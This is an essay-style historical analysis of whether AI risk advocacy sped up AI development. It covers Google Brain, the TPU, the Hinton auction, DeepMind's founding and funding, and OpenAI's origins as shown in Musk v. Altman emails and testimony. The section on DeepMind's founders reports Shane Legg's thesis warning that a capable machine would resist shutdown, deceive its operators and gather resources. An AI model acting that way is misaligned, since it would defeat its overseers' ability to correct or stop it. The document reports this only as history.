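The example also covers only the cost of computing. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing four notable models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting company shares as pay. Cheaper chips don't reduce staff costs. If staff account for 40% of a project's cost and computing for the rest, making computing ten times cheaper still leaves 46% of the original cost. A buyer put off by the total cost would have had to wait longer than the table suggests.

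However, the example assumes that the buyer's budget stays fixed during the wait, which is probably too pessimistic. If the budget started at a tenth of the real one and grew 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs did, the gap would close in about 1.9 years even without better methods, and in about one year with them. The delay's length therefore depends heavily on whether companies outside the movement were already raising their AI spending for their own reasons.

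## What did Google, Baidu and other large companies do unprompted?

Between 2011 and 2018, several of the world's largest technology companies opened deep learning laboratories, and Google designed its own chip for neural networks. They gave mostly commercial reasons. They made the earliest of these decisions before DeepMind had shown much publicly and before OpenAI existed, so those decisions are the best evidence of what the industry would have done without the AI risk movement.

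### Google Brain

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project at X, Google's laboratory for speculative ideas. History of Information names its founders as the Google engineer Jeff Dean, the researcher Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, who had been interested in deep learning as a route to AI since 2006. Dean had written his 1990 undergraduate thesis on splitting the training of neural networks across many processors, according to *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025). According to X's own account, *Brain*, the team aimed to get deep learning out of the lab and into everyday products much faster.

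The team built the 2012 network, which they trained on 16,000 processor cores, to test their suspicion that much larger networks would be much more accurate (Dean and Ng, 2012, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*). It had over a billion connections, while most networks then had between one million and ten million. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes training such a network for three days on ten million small, unlabelled pictures. One of its units learned to respond strongly to cats, although nobody had told the network what a cat was. The team then trained the network further to sort ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories. It got only 15.8% right, but that was a 70% improvement on the previous best.

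Dean and Ng were already planning larger networks. They pointed out that a human brain has around 100 trillion connections, so there was "lots of room to grow". They also hoped to use the same approach for speech and language.

Google moved the team into its main business in late 2012. Dean (2015) reported in *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning* that dozens of groups at Google had used the team's software by February 2015. Their tasks included speech recognition, translation and predicting which advertisements people would click on. The last of these mattered a great deal because Google earned nearly all its revenue from advertising. Fortune (2016) put the number of deep learning projects at Google at more than 1,000.

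High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a summary of one of Dean's talks, reports that Google's first neural network for speech recognition cut word errors by 30%. It also reports that RankBrain, a neural network Google added to its search engine in 2015, became the third most important of the hundreds of signals that decide the order of results. The search team had hesitated to use a neural network because it is hard to find out why one made a mistake.

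### A chip for voice search

Google's engineers began discussing special chips for their data centres in 2006, but decided against them because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google reconsidered in 2013, when it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech.

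Google responded by designing the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running networks that had already been trained. It bought ordinary GPUs for training. Google aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, and its engineers designed the chip, built it and had it working in data centres within 15 months. The TPU ran Google's own programs on average about 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time.

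Google started its TPU chip project before it bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's needs would have been a poor reason for it anyway. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, ran on TPUs, but it used a convolutional network, and such networks made up only 5% of the chips' work in July 2016. The type of network behind RankBrain made up 61%, and another 29% included the type Google used for translation.

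Later TPUs could also train networks, and Google used them for many of the expensive models whose costs Cottier and colleagues estimated. Google's worry about the cost of voice search therefore led to some of the hardware behind frontier models.

### The auction for Hinton's company

Companies were bidding for AlexNet's three creators, Hinton and two of his students, within about two months of their winning the ImageNet contest. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the bidding war from interviews and documents. Kai Yu, a researcher who had recently joined the Chinese search company Baidu, knew Hinton from a conference, and Baidu offered the three $12 million to join it. Hinton turned the offer down, consulted lawyers and set up an auction in December 2012.

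Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind took part in the auction. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Baidu and Google kept bidding through $42 million and $43 million. Hinton and the students stopped the auction at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google.

The winner of an auction like this only has to pay slightly more than the second-highest bidder is willing to, so Baidu must have valued the three researchers at about $43 million or more. The bids were still rising when the auction ended. If Google had not bid, Baidu would probably have hired them. DeepMind was the only bidder with ties to the AI risk movement, and the outcome would have been almost the same without it. The winning bid was about 25 times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent in 2014.

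Google offered Hinton more than money. MIT Technology Review quotes Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, as saying that the company offered him the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Google was therefore already recruiting people with the promise of larger models three years before OpenAI was founded.

### Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Nvidia

Baidu's researchers had been developing deep learning products since July 2012, three months before AlexNet's contest result, according to NIPS's *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*. The products covered voice search, image search, online advertising, web search and translation. In 2013, the company set up its Institute of Deep Learning, which had a small office in Cupertino, California.

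In May 2014, Baidu hired Andrew Ng to run its research, including a new laboratory in Silicon Valley. MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu had budgeted $300 million over five years for the laboratory and a development office, and planned to hire 70 researchers and engineers for the laboratory by the end of 2015. The laboratory became known for a speech recognition system called Deep Speech, and some of its staff later published an early study of scaling. In 2017, Baidu announced a second Silicon Valley laboratory while profits from its traditional business were weakening, according to Caixin's *Baidu Set to Open Second AI Lab in Silicon Valley* (2017).

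When Baidu announced Ng's appointment, its chief executive, Robin Li, said in general terms that AI was becoming more important. Ng was more specific, telling the journalist Caleb Garling that the company was "only interested in tech that can influence 100 million users". An analyst quoted in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) thought that internet companies were racing to build digital assistants because they had run out of ways to improve typed keyword searches. Every search company would have had that reason even if nobody had written about AI risk.

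Facebook came to deep learning slightly later, announcing in December 2013 that Yann LeCun would lead its new AI laboratory. Braun (2014) lists the appointment alongside Google's purchase of Hinton's company and Amazon's new machine learning laboratory, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Facebook had been trying to buy DeepMind since late 2012, according to Metz and colleagues.

Microsoft's work on deep learning started with speech recognition, and its scientists presented their research in 2011. LeCun, then still a professor in New York, called the approach "the hottest thing in the speech recognition field" in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (2012). Microsoft made its bids for Hinton's company after its own researchers had measured improvements on telephone conversations.

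Nvidia mostly supplied the others. Google was buying GPUs for training from 2013. Jouppi and colleagues note that researchers often used Nvidia's K80 card in 2015, and that a cloud company chose it for a new service as late as September 2016.

### How much money went into AI

The longest series on corporate investment comes from the data firm Quid, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) publishes it.

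| Year | Corporate investment in AI (billions of dollars) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – |
| 2014 | 19.0 | 31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | 34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | 33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 48% |

These totals cover deals that put money into AI companies or change who owns them, including takeovers, minority stakes, private funding rounds and share offerings. They are far larger than AI Impacts' $5 billion for 2016, partly because that figure covers only equity deals with startups. But they leave out companies' spending on their own research and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) points out. They therefore exclude the salaries at Google Brain, the cost of the TPU and most of what the large companies did themselves.

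Large companies' takeovers and other deals showed a similar trend. *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in *The Economist*, reports that technology companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010, an average increase of 32% a year. The $8.5 billion figure also came from Quid, so it isn't an independent check on the table.

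AlphaGo may have contributed to the faster growth in investment in 2017 and 2018. It beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, in games that 200 million people watched. If AlphaGo caused all of the acceleration, then without it investment would have kept growing at 33% a year, totalled about $60 billion in 2018, and reached the actual 2018 figure in 2019, a year late. This probably overstates the delay, since products such as voice search and translation were also improving in those years. AlphaGo counts towards the AI risk movement's influence only if DeepMind would not have existed without the movement.

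### Looking for the movement's influence

Apart from Google's purchase of DeepMind, these decisions are hard to trace to AI risk advocacy. Google Brain's founders had been interested in neural networks for years. Google designed the TPU because of a forecast about voice search, and Baidu competed for Hinton because Kai Yu already knew him and had noticed AlexNet.

Google had some contact with the movement. Mediamatic's *The Singularity Summit 2007* lists Norvig as a speaker at the Singularity Institute's conference, four years before Google Brain began. Google also hired Ray Kurzweil, who had helped start that conference, but only at the end of 2012, when Google Brain was well established. Kurzweil had been predicting superhuman AI since before the institute existed, so even this link has more to do with enthusiasm for AGI than with warnings about it.

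Google's co-founder Larry Page heard the warnings and rejected them. Metz and colleagues describe an argument at a party in July 2015, in which Elon Musk said that competition between humans and intelligent machines would destroy humanity. Page wanted to pursue that future anyway and accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life. Google had been investing in deep learning for four years by then, so Page's reaction can't explain how the work began, but it makes fear an unlikely hidden motive.

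### Better advertisements or AGI?

The main objection to this evidence is that the companies were investing in narrow products rather than general systems. A better speech recogniser earns money as soon as it works, but nobody knew whether a general system would work or what people would pay for it. If the companies wanted only narrow products, they might have spent billions on deep learning without ever training anything like GPT-3.

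The networks that Google used support this objection. The six that Jouppi and colleagues chose to represent 95% of the TPU's work had between 5 million and 100 million weights, so the largest was less than twice the size of AlexNet. GPT-3 had 175 billion. A company with a product such as voice search pays to run the network every time somebody uses it, and people won't wait long for an answer, so the company has strong reasons to keep the network small. The TPU made larger networks cheaper to run, but growing use of such products would not by itself have led Google to make a network thousands of times larger.

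Google's early record also suggests that wanting AGI was not enough. Page, whose father was a professor of computer science and AI, had wanted it for a long time. In an interview in 2000, the year the Singularity Institute was founded, he described AI as "the ultimate version of Google", a search engine that would understand everything on the web (Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*). He thought Google was nowhere near that but could get closer step by step.

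Modha's *Google and AI* (2007) reports a lecture in which Page guessed that the brain's algorithms were fairly simple, because human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes. He concluded that AI would need "a lot of computation" more than clever algorithms, and he said it was closer than people thought. AI laboratories later made a similar argument for scaling. Nielsen's *Question for Marc Andreessen* quotes Page as saying that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" on a large scale.

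Google seems to have had almost no one working on AI in 2008, three years before Google Brain, although it was one of the world's richest technology companies. Its co-founder Larry Page wanted AI and expected computing power to deliver it. In an interview with Serwer (2008), he said he had repeatedly told the whole company that he wanted people to work on AI, "so we end up with five people working on it". He mentioned this to show that speculative projects cost shareholders very little.

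Ben Goertzel, who ran a small company that was trying to build AGI, got the same impression when he gave a talk at Google in 2007. As he remembered it, Norvig introduced the talk by saying that Page had asked him whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI", another name for AGI. Norvig had responded by entering "Human-level intelligence" in the company's planning spreadsheet for 2030, and within an hour a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, concluded that Google was making no serious effort to build AGI and predicted that if it ever got one, "they will buy it rather than build it".

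The movement may also have influenced Page's question in Norvig's story, since Page said he had been hearing a lot about Strong AI, and the Singularity Institute had started its conference the year before. But the question led only to a joke in a spreadsheet, and Page had been talking about AI since 2000.

Goertzel's reason for his prediction has held up less well. He thought Google's culture of skilled programming and huge amounts of data was wrong for AGI, which he saw as a deep problem about the nature of thought. Large language models later came from that same combination. Google may have had little interest in AGI in 2007, but it was already good at much of what building these models would require.

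Work on narrow products also led to general methods. In a talk summarised by High Scalability, Dean said that speech, text and pictures could all use the same building blocks, and that results tended to improve with more data and a bigger model. Sutskever and two colleagues at Google built a translation system that turned one sequence of words into another. Other teams then used the idea to suggest email replies and, combined with image recognition, to caption pictures. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, a design they had tested mainly on translation. It became the basis of GPT-3, a general language model.

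In 2012, Google's researchers trained a network with a billion connections, well beyond what its products needed, but the experiment used existing computers for three days. A training run that cost millions of dollars would have needed a stronger case. The commercial record makes it very likely that the chips, the skilled staff and most of the methods would have existed by about 2018 without the movement. It is much weaker evidence that one of these companies would have paid for a very large general model soon afterwards.

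## Would DeepMind have been founded and funded anyway?

DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when the large technology companies mostly wanted better products. The AI risk movement also played a much larger part in DeepMind's start than in theirs. One of the three founders already thought that AI might wipe out humanity, and the founders met Thiel, their first major investor, through the movement.

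### The three founders

Demis Hassabis wanted to build powerful AI long before he met anyone from the movement. His biographer, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis had this ambition from about age 17. That was around 1993, seven years before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. In his late teens, Hassabis read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and machines, and concluded that a big enough computer could do whatever a brain does.

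Hassabis first tried video games. According to tianpan.co (2026), a summary of Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, he founded Elixir Studios in 1998, and the company planned to simulate a country with about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs and routines. The game it released in 2003 covered a single city, and the company closed in 2005. The blogger millicosm writes in *Book Review* that programming game characters had convinced Hassabis that hand-written rules could not lead to powerful AI. He turned instead to studying how the brain works, and took a doctorate in neuroscience.

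Shane Legg had approached the subject through mathematics. His 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, built on AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build it because it would need infinite computing power, but it gave "general intelligence" an exact meaning. According to tianpan.co, Legg ended the thesis by warning that a capable machine with almost any goal would have reasons to resist being switched off, deceive its operators and gather resources. In 2011 he called AI his "number one risk for this century".

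Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at a neuroscience unit of University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was the best friend of Hassabis's younger brother, and had started a telephone helpline and worked on human rights policy. So the movement didn't bring the founders together.

Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted to hasten superintelligence. If the talk made Legg keener to build AI, it would have done so without AI risk advocacy too. Legg also had a reason to start DeepMind in 2010 that was unrelated to fear of AI. Hassabis recalls, in an interview transcript on versolexis, that Legg used to blog about when AGI would arrive. The founders extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and predicted that it would take about 20 years.

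### How they reached Thiel

The founders met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit. Legg's connection to Yudkowsky got them speaking slots, which Metz and colleagues report ensured them an invitation to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel there. Hassabis expected the other guests to ask for money, so he talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited the founders back the next day to pitch. He and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million.

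Hassabis might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky. He says he had been preparing for the meeting for a year, so he had chosen Thiel well before the party. Thiel was also an investor who heard pitches for a living. But the summit made the approach much easier, particularly for three people from London without contacts in California.

DeepMind also had to win over Thiel's partners, who had doubts. Mallaby told Ferriss that the strongest support came from one of them, Luke Nosek, who had championed the firm's investment in SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. When the others objected to a company in London, Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings. Mallaby describes him as an enthusiast who fell in love with founders and their ideas, and doesn't mention any fear of AI. Thiel was fascinated by the singularity, the imagined point at which people lose control of intelligent technology,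 but he also liked bets that other investors thought foolish. He could have had both motives without AI risk advocacy.

### Who else might have paid

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis had "no plan B" in 2010 and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest. Hassabis remembers that almost nobody was working on AI and everyone thought it was a dead end. Both men may be exaggerating, since founders and biographers like a story of long odds.

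The price of the deal is better evidence. By Mallaby's account, half of DeepMind sold for about $2 million, which valued the company at $4 million. Google paid more than 160 times that valuation less than four years later. A founder with a second serious offer would probably not have sold half his company for so little.

London investors were an unlikely source of money. When Hassabis was raising funds for Elixir in the 1990s, a venture capitalist there took him to lunch, gave him too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university but couldn't. Google was the obvious company for the work, but it had about five people working on AI in 2008.

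At least one investor had no obvious link to the movement. Neuron Makers reports that Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, also put money into DeepMind. This shows that the idea could appeal to others without such a link, although they may have found it easier to invest after Thiel had.

The shortage of willing investors didn't last long. Another review of Mallaby's biography, *Book review*, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had given up on investing more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. By the end of that year, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. If Thiel had turned the founders down in 2010, they would have had to survive about two years before money became much easier to find.

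If Hassabis and Legg had started after AlexNet, they might not have founded the same company. Researchers cost far more by then, and even the real DeepMind, with two years of work behind it, quickly dropped out of the auction for Hinton's company. Google could have hired the two of them, as it hired Hinton. But Hassabis had wanted to build AI for 17 years and probably wouldn't have given up after one refusal, so they seem more likely to have started late than not at all.

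### The later investors and the sale

Musk invested in DeepMind because of a warning from Hassabis. The two met in about 2012 at a conference that Thiel's fund organised, and Musk later told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon bought a small stake to be closer to the technology.

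Jaan Tallinn says his fund skipped DeepMind's first funding round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, although some accounts mistakenly name him alongside Thiel as an original funder. His fund's investment probably didn't determine whether DeepMind survived.

Fundraising became a problem anyway. Founders Fund decided at the last minute not to lead the third round, although it still put some money in. Researchers' salaries were rising, and according to millicosm, Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, so he decided to sell the company.

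Musk may have helped Google find DeepMind. Both reviews of Mallaby's book report that Musk bragged about his stake to Larry Page, while Metz and colleagues emphasise that Page saw DeepMind's software playing Atari games. Musk then tried to buy the company, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk didn't have enough computers. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did. Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those as about AI.

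Because of their fears about AI, DeepMind's founders wanted the sale to include a ban on military use of their technology and an independent board to oversee AGI. Facebook refused these terms and Google accepted them, paying $650 million in early 2014. Founders without these fears might have found Facebook's offer more tempting, though Google would still have had more computers and a leader who had wanted AI for years. The conditions don't seem to have slowed the work. The board met once, in August 2015. When the founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, the company raised their pay and they stayed.

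Mallaby estimates that Google went on to spend nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research for a decade. Google would probably have spent part of that on AI even if DeepMind had not existed. Before the auction for Hinton's company, Page had given his head of engineering a nearly unlimited budget to hire AI experts. Facebook found a substitute for DeepMind in LeCun's laboratory, and Zuckerberg interviewed researchers for it.

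Another lab with DeepMind's purpose is harder to find. Google Brain had proved its worth by improving products such as speech recognition and advertising, whereas Hassabis refused to say what his product would be when Founders Fund's partners asked, answering only that AGI would change every product. The sale to Google gave people who wanted to build AGI a large, steady budget, and Google had shown little sign of creating such a group itself.

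### Atari

DeepMind's first well-known result combined a neural network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The network took the screen image of an Atari video game as input and estimated how many points would follow from each possible move. After each move, the training method shifted the estimate for that move towards the points just scored plus the network's estimate for the best next move. Over many games, the network learned to value moves that led to points only later. In December 2013, the team showed the system playing Breakout at the largest machine learning conference.

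DeepMind's researchers took both main parts of their system from universities. The network was convolutional, like AlexNet. David Silver, who had co-founded Elixir with Hassabis, learned reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta under Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard textbook, and finished his doctorate in 2009, before DeepMind existed. Other groups were also trying to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning. In 2013, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained a network to drive in a racing game from the images on the screen, although it used an evolutionary method instead of DeepMind's.

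Without DeepMind, another group would probably have built something like its Atari system within a year or two. But few groups would have tried as hard to make one program learn many different games, a goal that mattered to Hassabis because he wanted to build general intelligence.

### AlphaGo

Go is much harder than chess for a program that works by looking ahead, because each turn offers many more possible moves. There are 129,960 ways to play the first two moves, compared with 400 in chess. AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a small part of the possible sequences of moves. DeepMind trained the first version partly on human games. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from millions of games against itself.

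Metz and colleagues report that most researchers had thought beating a top player was another ten years away. If they were right about everyone except DeepMind, AlphaGo came about a decade early. But they had not foreseen how quickly deep learning would improve, so their forecast is a poor guide to what rivals could do. Silver had already helped develop the methods behind the first programs to play at master level on a small 9-by-9 board. Facebook also had a team working on Go, and in January 2016 Zuckerberg announced that its program was about as good as the best older ones. It was still far behind AlphaGo. It seems more plausible that another team would have won one to four years later than ten years later.

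Few people needed a Go program, so its effect on the pace of AI came mainly through publicity. DeepMind offered a $1 million prize for its Go match and invited as many journalists as it could, hoping to outdo the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. Mallaby dates AI's escape from "total nerd obscurity" to the Go match.

The comparison with Deep Blue is another reason to doubt that AlphaGo's publicity mattered so much. Deep Blue's match caused a media sensation too, yet investors were avoiding AI in 2010. By 2016, neural networks were already improving speech recognition and search, so investors had something to put money into. Even if AlphaGo caused all of the faster growth in corporate AI investment in 2017 and 2018, it brought the 2018 total forward by only about a year. Those figures cover the whole world, including China, where AlphaGo's match made a strong impression.

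### Did DeepMind bring language models closer?

For several years, DeepMind's leaders put little effort into large language models, which later transformed the industry. *Book review* argues that they underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind as a result. It quotes Mallaby's description of Hassabis and his colleagues disparaging OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". In 2022, DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, but OpenAI had released GPT-3 two years earlier.

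DeepMind could even have slowed progress on language models for a while. It hired many strong researchers and had them work on games and protein folding. Some of them might otherwise have joined Google Brain, whose staff invented the Transformer. But developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to improve language models after the first stage of training, and DeepMind did more than any other company to popularize that method. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

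DeepMind's example also created rivals, although Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in a single team, like the scientists of the Manhattan Project. That hope ended when Musk, after failing to buy DeepMind, helped to found OpenAI as a competitor. Mallaby leans towards thinking that some race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, citing Mallaby's own evidence that Musk and his co-founder Sam Altman started OpenAI for personal reasons.

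### The three worlds

Without the warnings, DeepMind would probably still have opened in 2010, or a few months later. Hassabis would have had the same ambition and Legg the same forecasts. The main uncertainty is the summit, since Thiel's donations helped pay for it and he might have given less to an institute that only wanted to build AGI. But his fascination with the singularity and his investment in DeepMind suggest that such an institute would have interested him. Without the remark about Mars, Musk might not have invested or boasted to Page, and Google might have noticed DeepMind later.

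Without the network, the founders would not have had the summit or the introduction. They might have reached Thiel or Nosek another way within months, or waited until about 2013 for investors to change their minds. A reasonable estimate of the delay is a few months to two and a half years, with some chance that they would have ended up working for Google. The effect on AI as a whole would have been smaller, because Google Brain and the university groups would have continued their work, and a later DeepMind would have started with better chips and methods.

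Without the labs, DeepMind would not have existed. The Atari result would probably have come a year or two later and a champion Go program one to four years later, while corporate investment would have lagged by at most about a year. The direct effect on language models could have been close to zero, but the indirect effect could have been much larger, because Musk might never have helped start OpenAI if he had not lost DeepMind to Google.

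## Would OpenAI have been founded anyway?

A little over a year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, suggested to Elon Musk that they build a rival. Their non-profit, OpenAI, opened in December 2015. Its other leading founders were Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, and Greg Brockman, an engineer who had just left the payments company Stripe.

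In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for abandoning the non-profit's mission, and Microsoft for helping them do it. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, made years of private emails public, and the founders testified in Oakland in April and May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never had to decide why the founders had started OpenAI.

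### "Someone other than Google"

The best evidence is an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. Altman had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would own the technology and the researchers would be paid like startup employees.

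Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. By late June, Altman had a plan for a first team of seven to ten people and a board of Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

Altman's email to Elon Musk is strong evidence that fear played a part, because someone who saw AI only as a useful product would not have asked whether it could be stopped. But Altman was also seeking support from Musk, who was very rich and had recently lost DeepMind to Google, so Altman may have chosen the argument to appeal to him.

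Musk's own fear is easier to establish, because he kept expressing it when he had nothing to gain. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind probably had a better than 10% chance of building a true artificial mind within two or three years. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk's own demands for control could lead to the same thing.

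Most of these messages are about who would control AGI, whereas the AI risk movement mainly warned that humans would not be able to control it. Someone could fear a Google monopoly on AGI simply because they believed that AGI was possible and would be very powerful, as enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil had been saying for years. Some of the fear behind OpenAI could therefore have existed without the movement's warnings.

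### What the founders said under oath

Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*).

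The dates don't quite fit the idea that the argument with Page led Musk to accept Altman's plan. Metz and colleagues place the argument in July 2015, after Musk had accepted the plan. Either there was an earlier argument, or the insult strengthened a decision Musk had already made.

Altman testified that the founders didn't want any one person to control AGI. He also said he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that it seemed hopeless (Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. Brockman spent much of his testimony answering questions about money, and said he had wanted fair compensation.

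All four had reasons to remember events in ways that suited them. Musk needed to show that OpenAI had been a charity with a clear purpose, and Altman needed to show that Musk was the one who wanted control. But their testimony about Google agrees with the emails, and neither side gained much from that point.

### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

The movement had two obvious chances to influence the founders in the year before Altman's email. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together leading AI researchers and people who had been warning about AI. Musk attended and made his $10 million gift to the institute the same month.

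A reader commented under *OpenAI Email Archives* that both Musk and Altman had read Bostrom's book and met him at least once in 2015. The emails mention neither the book nor the conference, but they show that the founders knew the movement's arguments. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent sent Musk a blog post arguing that giving AI away might make it more dangerous. Sutskever answered within hours, discussing a "hard takeoff", the movement's term for a sudden jump to overwhelming ability. He conceded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

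Musk's fear dates from his conversation with Hassabis in about 2012, before the book and the conference, so neither can have started it. The movement's influence on Altman is harder to rule out, since he was writing about AGI on his blog in the months before he approached Musk. The book and the conference probably made the project easier to propose by turning a strange private worry into something that serious people discussed. That may have affected when OpenAI was founded more than whether it was.

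### Rivalry, money and the work itself

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk's real aim was to beat Google. Some of the testimony supports him. Brockman recalled Musk announcing in February 2018 that he would pursue AGI at Tesla and would not work on safety there, because catching up mattered most. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, said that he had objected to this race in front of the whole staff and that Musk had called him a jackass. Both witnesses own stakes in OpenAI, Achiam's worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. But in 2015, Musk would have behaved in much the same way whether he feared Google's AGI or wanted to beat Google.

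Brockman had thought about money too. In private notes from September 2017, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion (Roytburg 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*). The notes are weaker evidence about 2015, when the founders chose a non-profit and offered most recruits less than they could earn elsewhere. The founding team's first offers were $175,000 a year. Facebook was paying $800,000, mostly in shares, to one researcher OpenAI wanted, and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Sutskever also took a large cut from his $6 million offer, though OpenAI paid him $1.9 million in 2016.

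The work itself also attracted Sutskever and Brockman. In an enthusiastic memo to Musk in July 2017, Sutskever argued that neural networks had been the right approach all along, and that within as little as four years there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. He would have believed this at Google too, where he had far more computing power, but OpenAI gave him a small group with AGI as its explicit goal.

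Open research was partly a way for OpenAI to recruit researchers. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and Sutskever described sharing everything as the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes". Founders who did not fear AI could have made researchers the same offer, but they would have needed a donor as motivated by openness as Musk was by his concern about DeepMind.

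### Musk's money

The founders first planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, so he told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI's tax filings, published in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show that the real sums were much smaller.

| Year | Contributions (millions of dollars) | Expenses (millions of dollars) |
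|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 |

Expenses fell in 2019 because most of the staff moved to a new company. Contributions over the five years total about $133 million, or 13% of the announced $1 billion.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to AP. Altman testified that this was 28% of the non-profit's funding from 2015 to 2020 (California Insider), which agrees with the filings. OpenAI depended on Musk more heavily at the start, since his gifts equal about four-fifths of all contributions recorded for 2016 and 2017. That fraction is approximate because some of his money may appear in other years or have reached OpenAI through another charity.

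OpenAI might have found enough money to open without Musk. It spent only $11 million in its first full year, and Altman, who says he gave more than $20 million himself, knew plenty of rich people. But Musk also brought fame and a funding pledge large enough to reassure recruits, although Brockman testified that Musk's name put some of them off. In 2023 Altman texted Musk that he didn't think OpenAI "would have happened without you", but he was trying to calm an angry former partner, so he had reason to overstate Musk's importance.

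Musk stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in 2017, during the argument over control. Altman testified that this left OpenAI running "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under half of that. The major donors included the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the video game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

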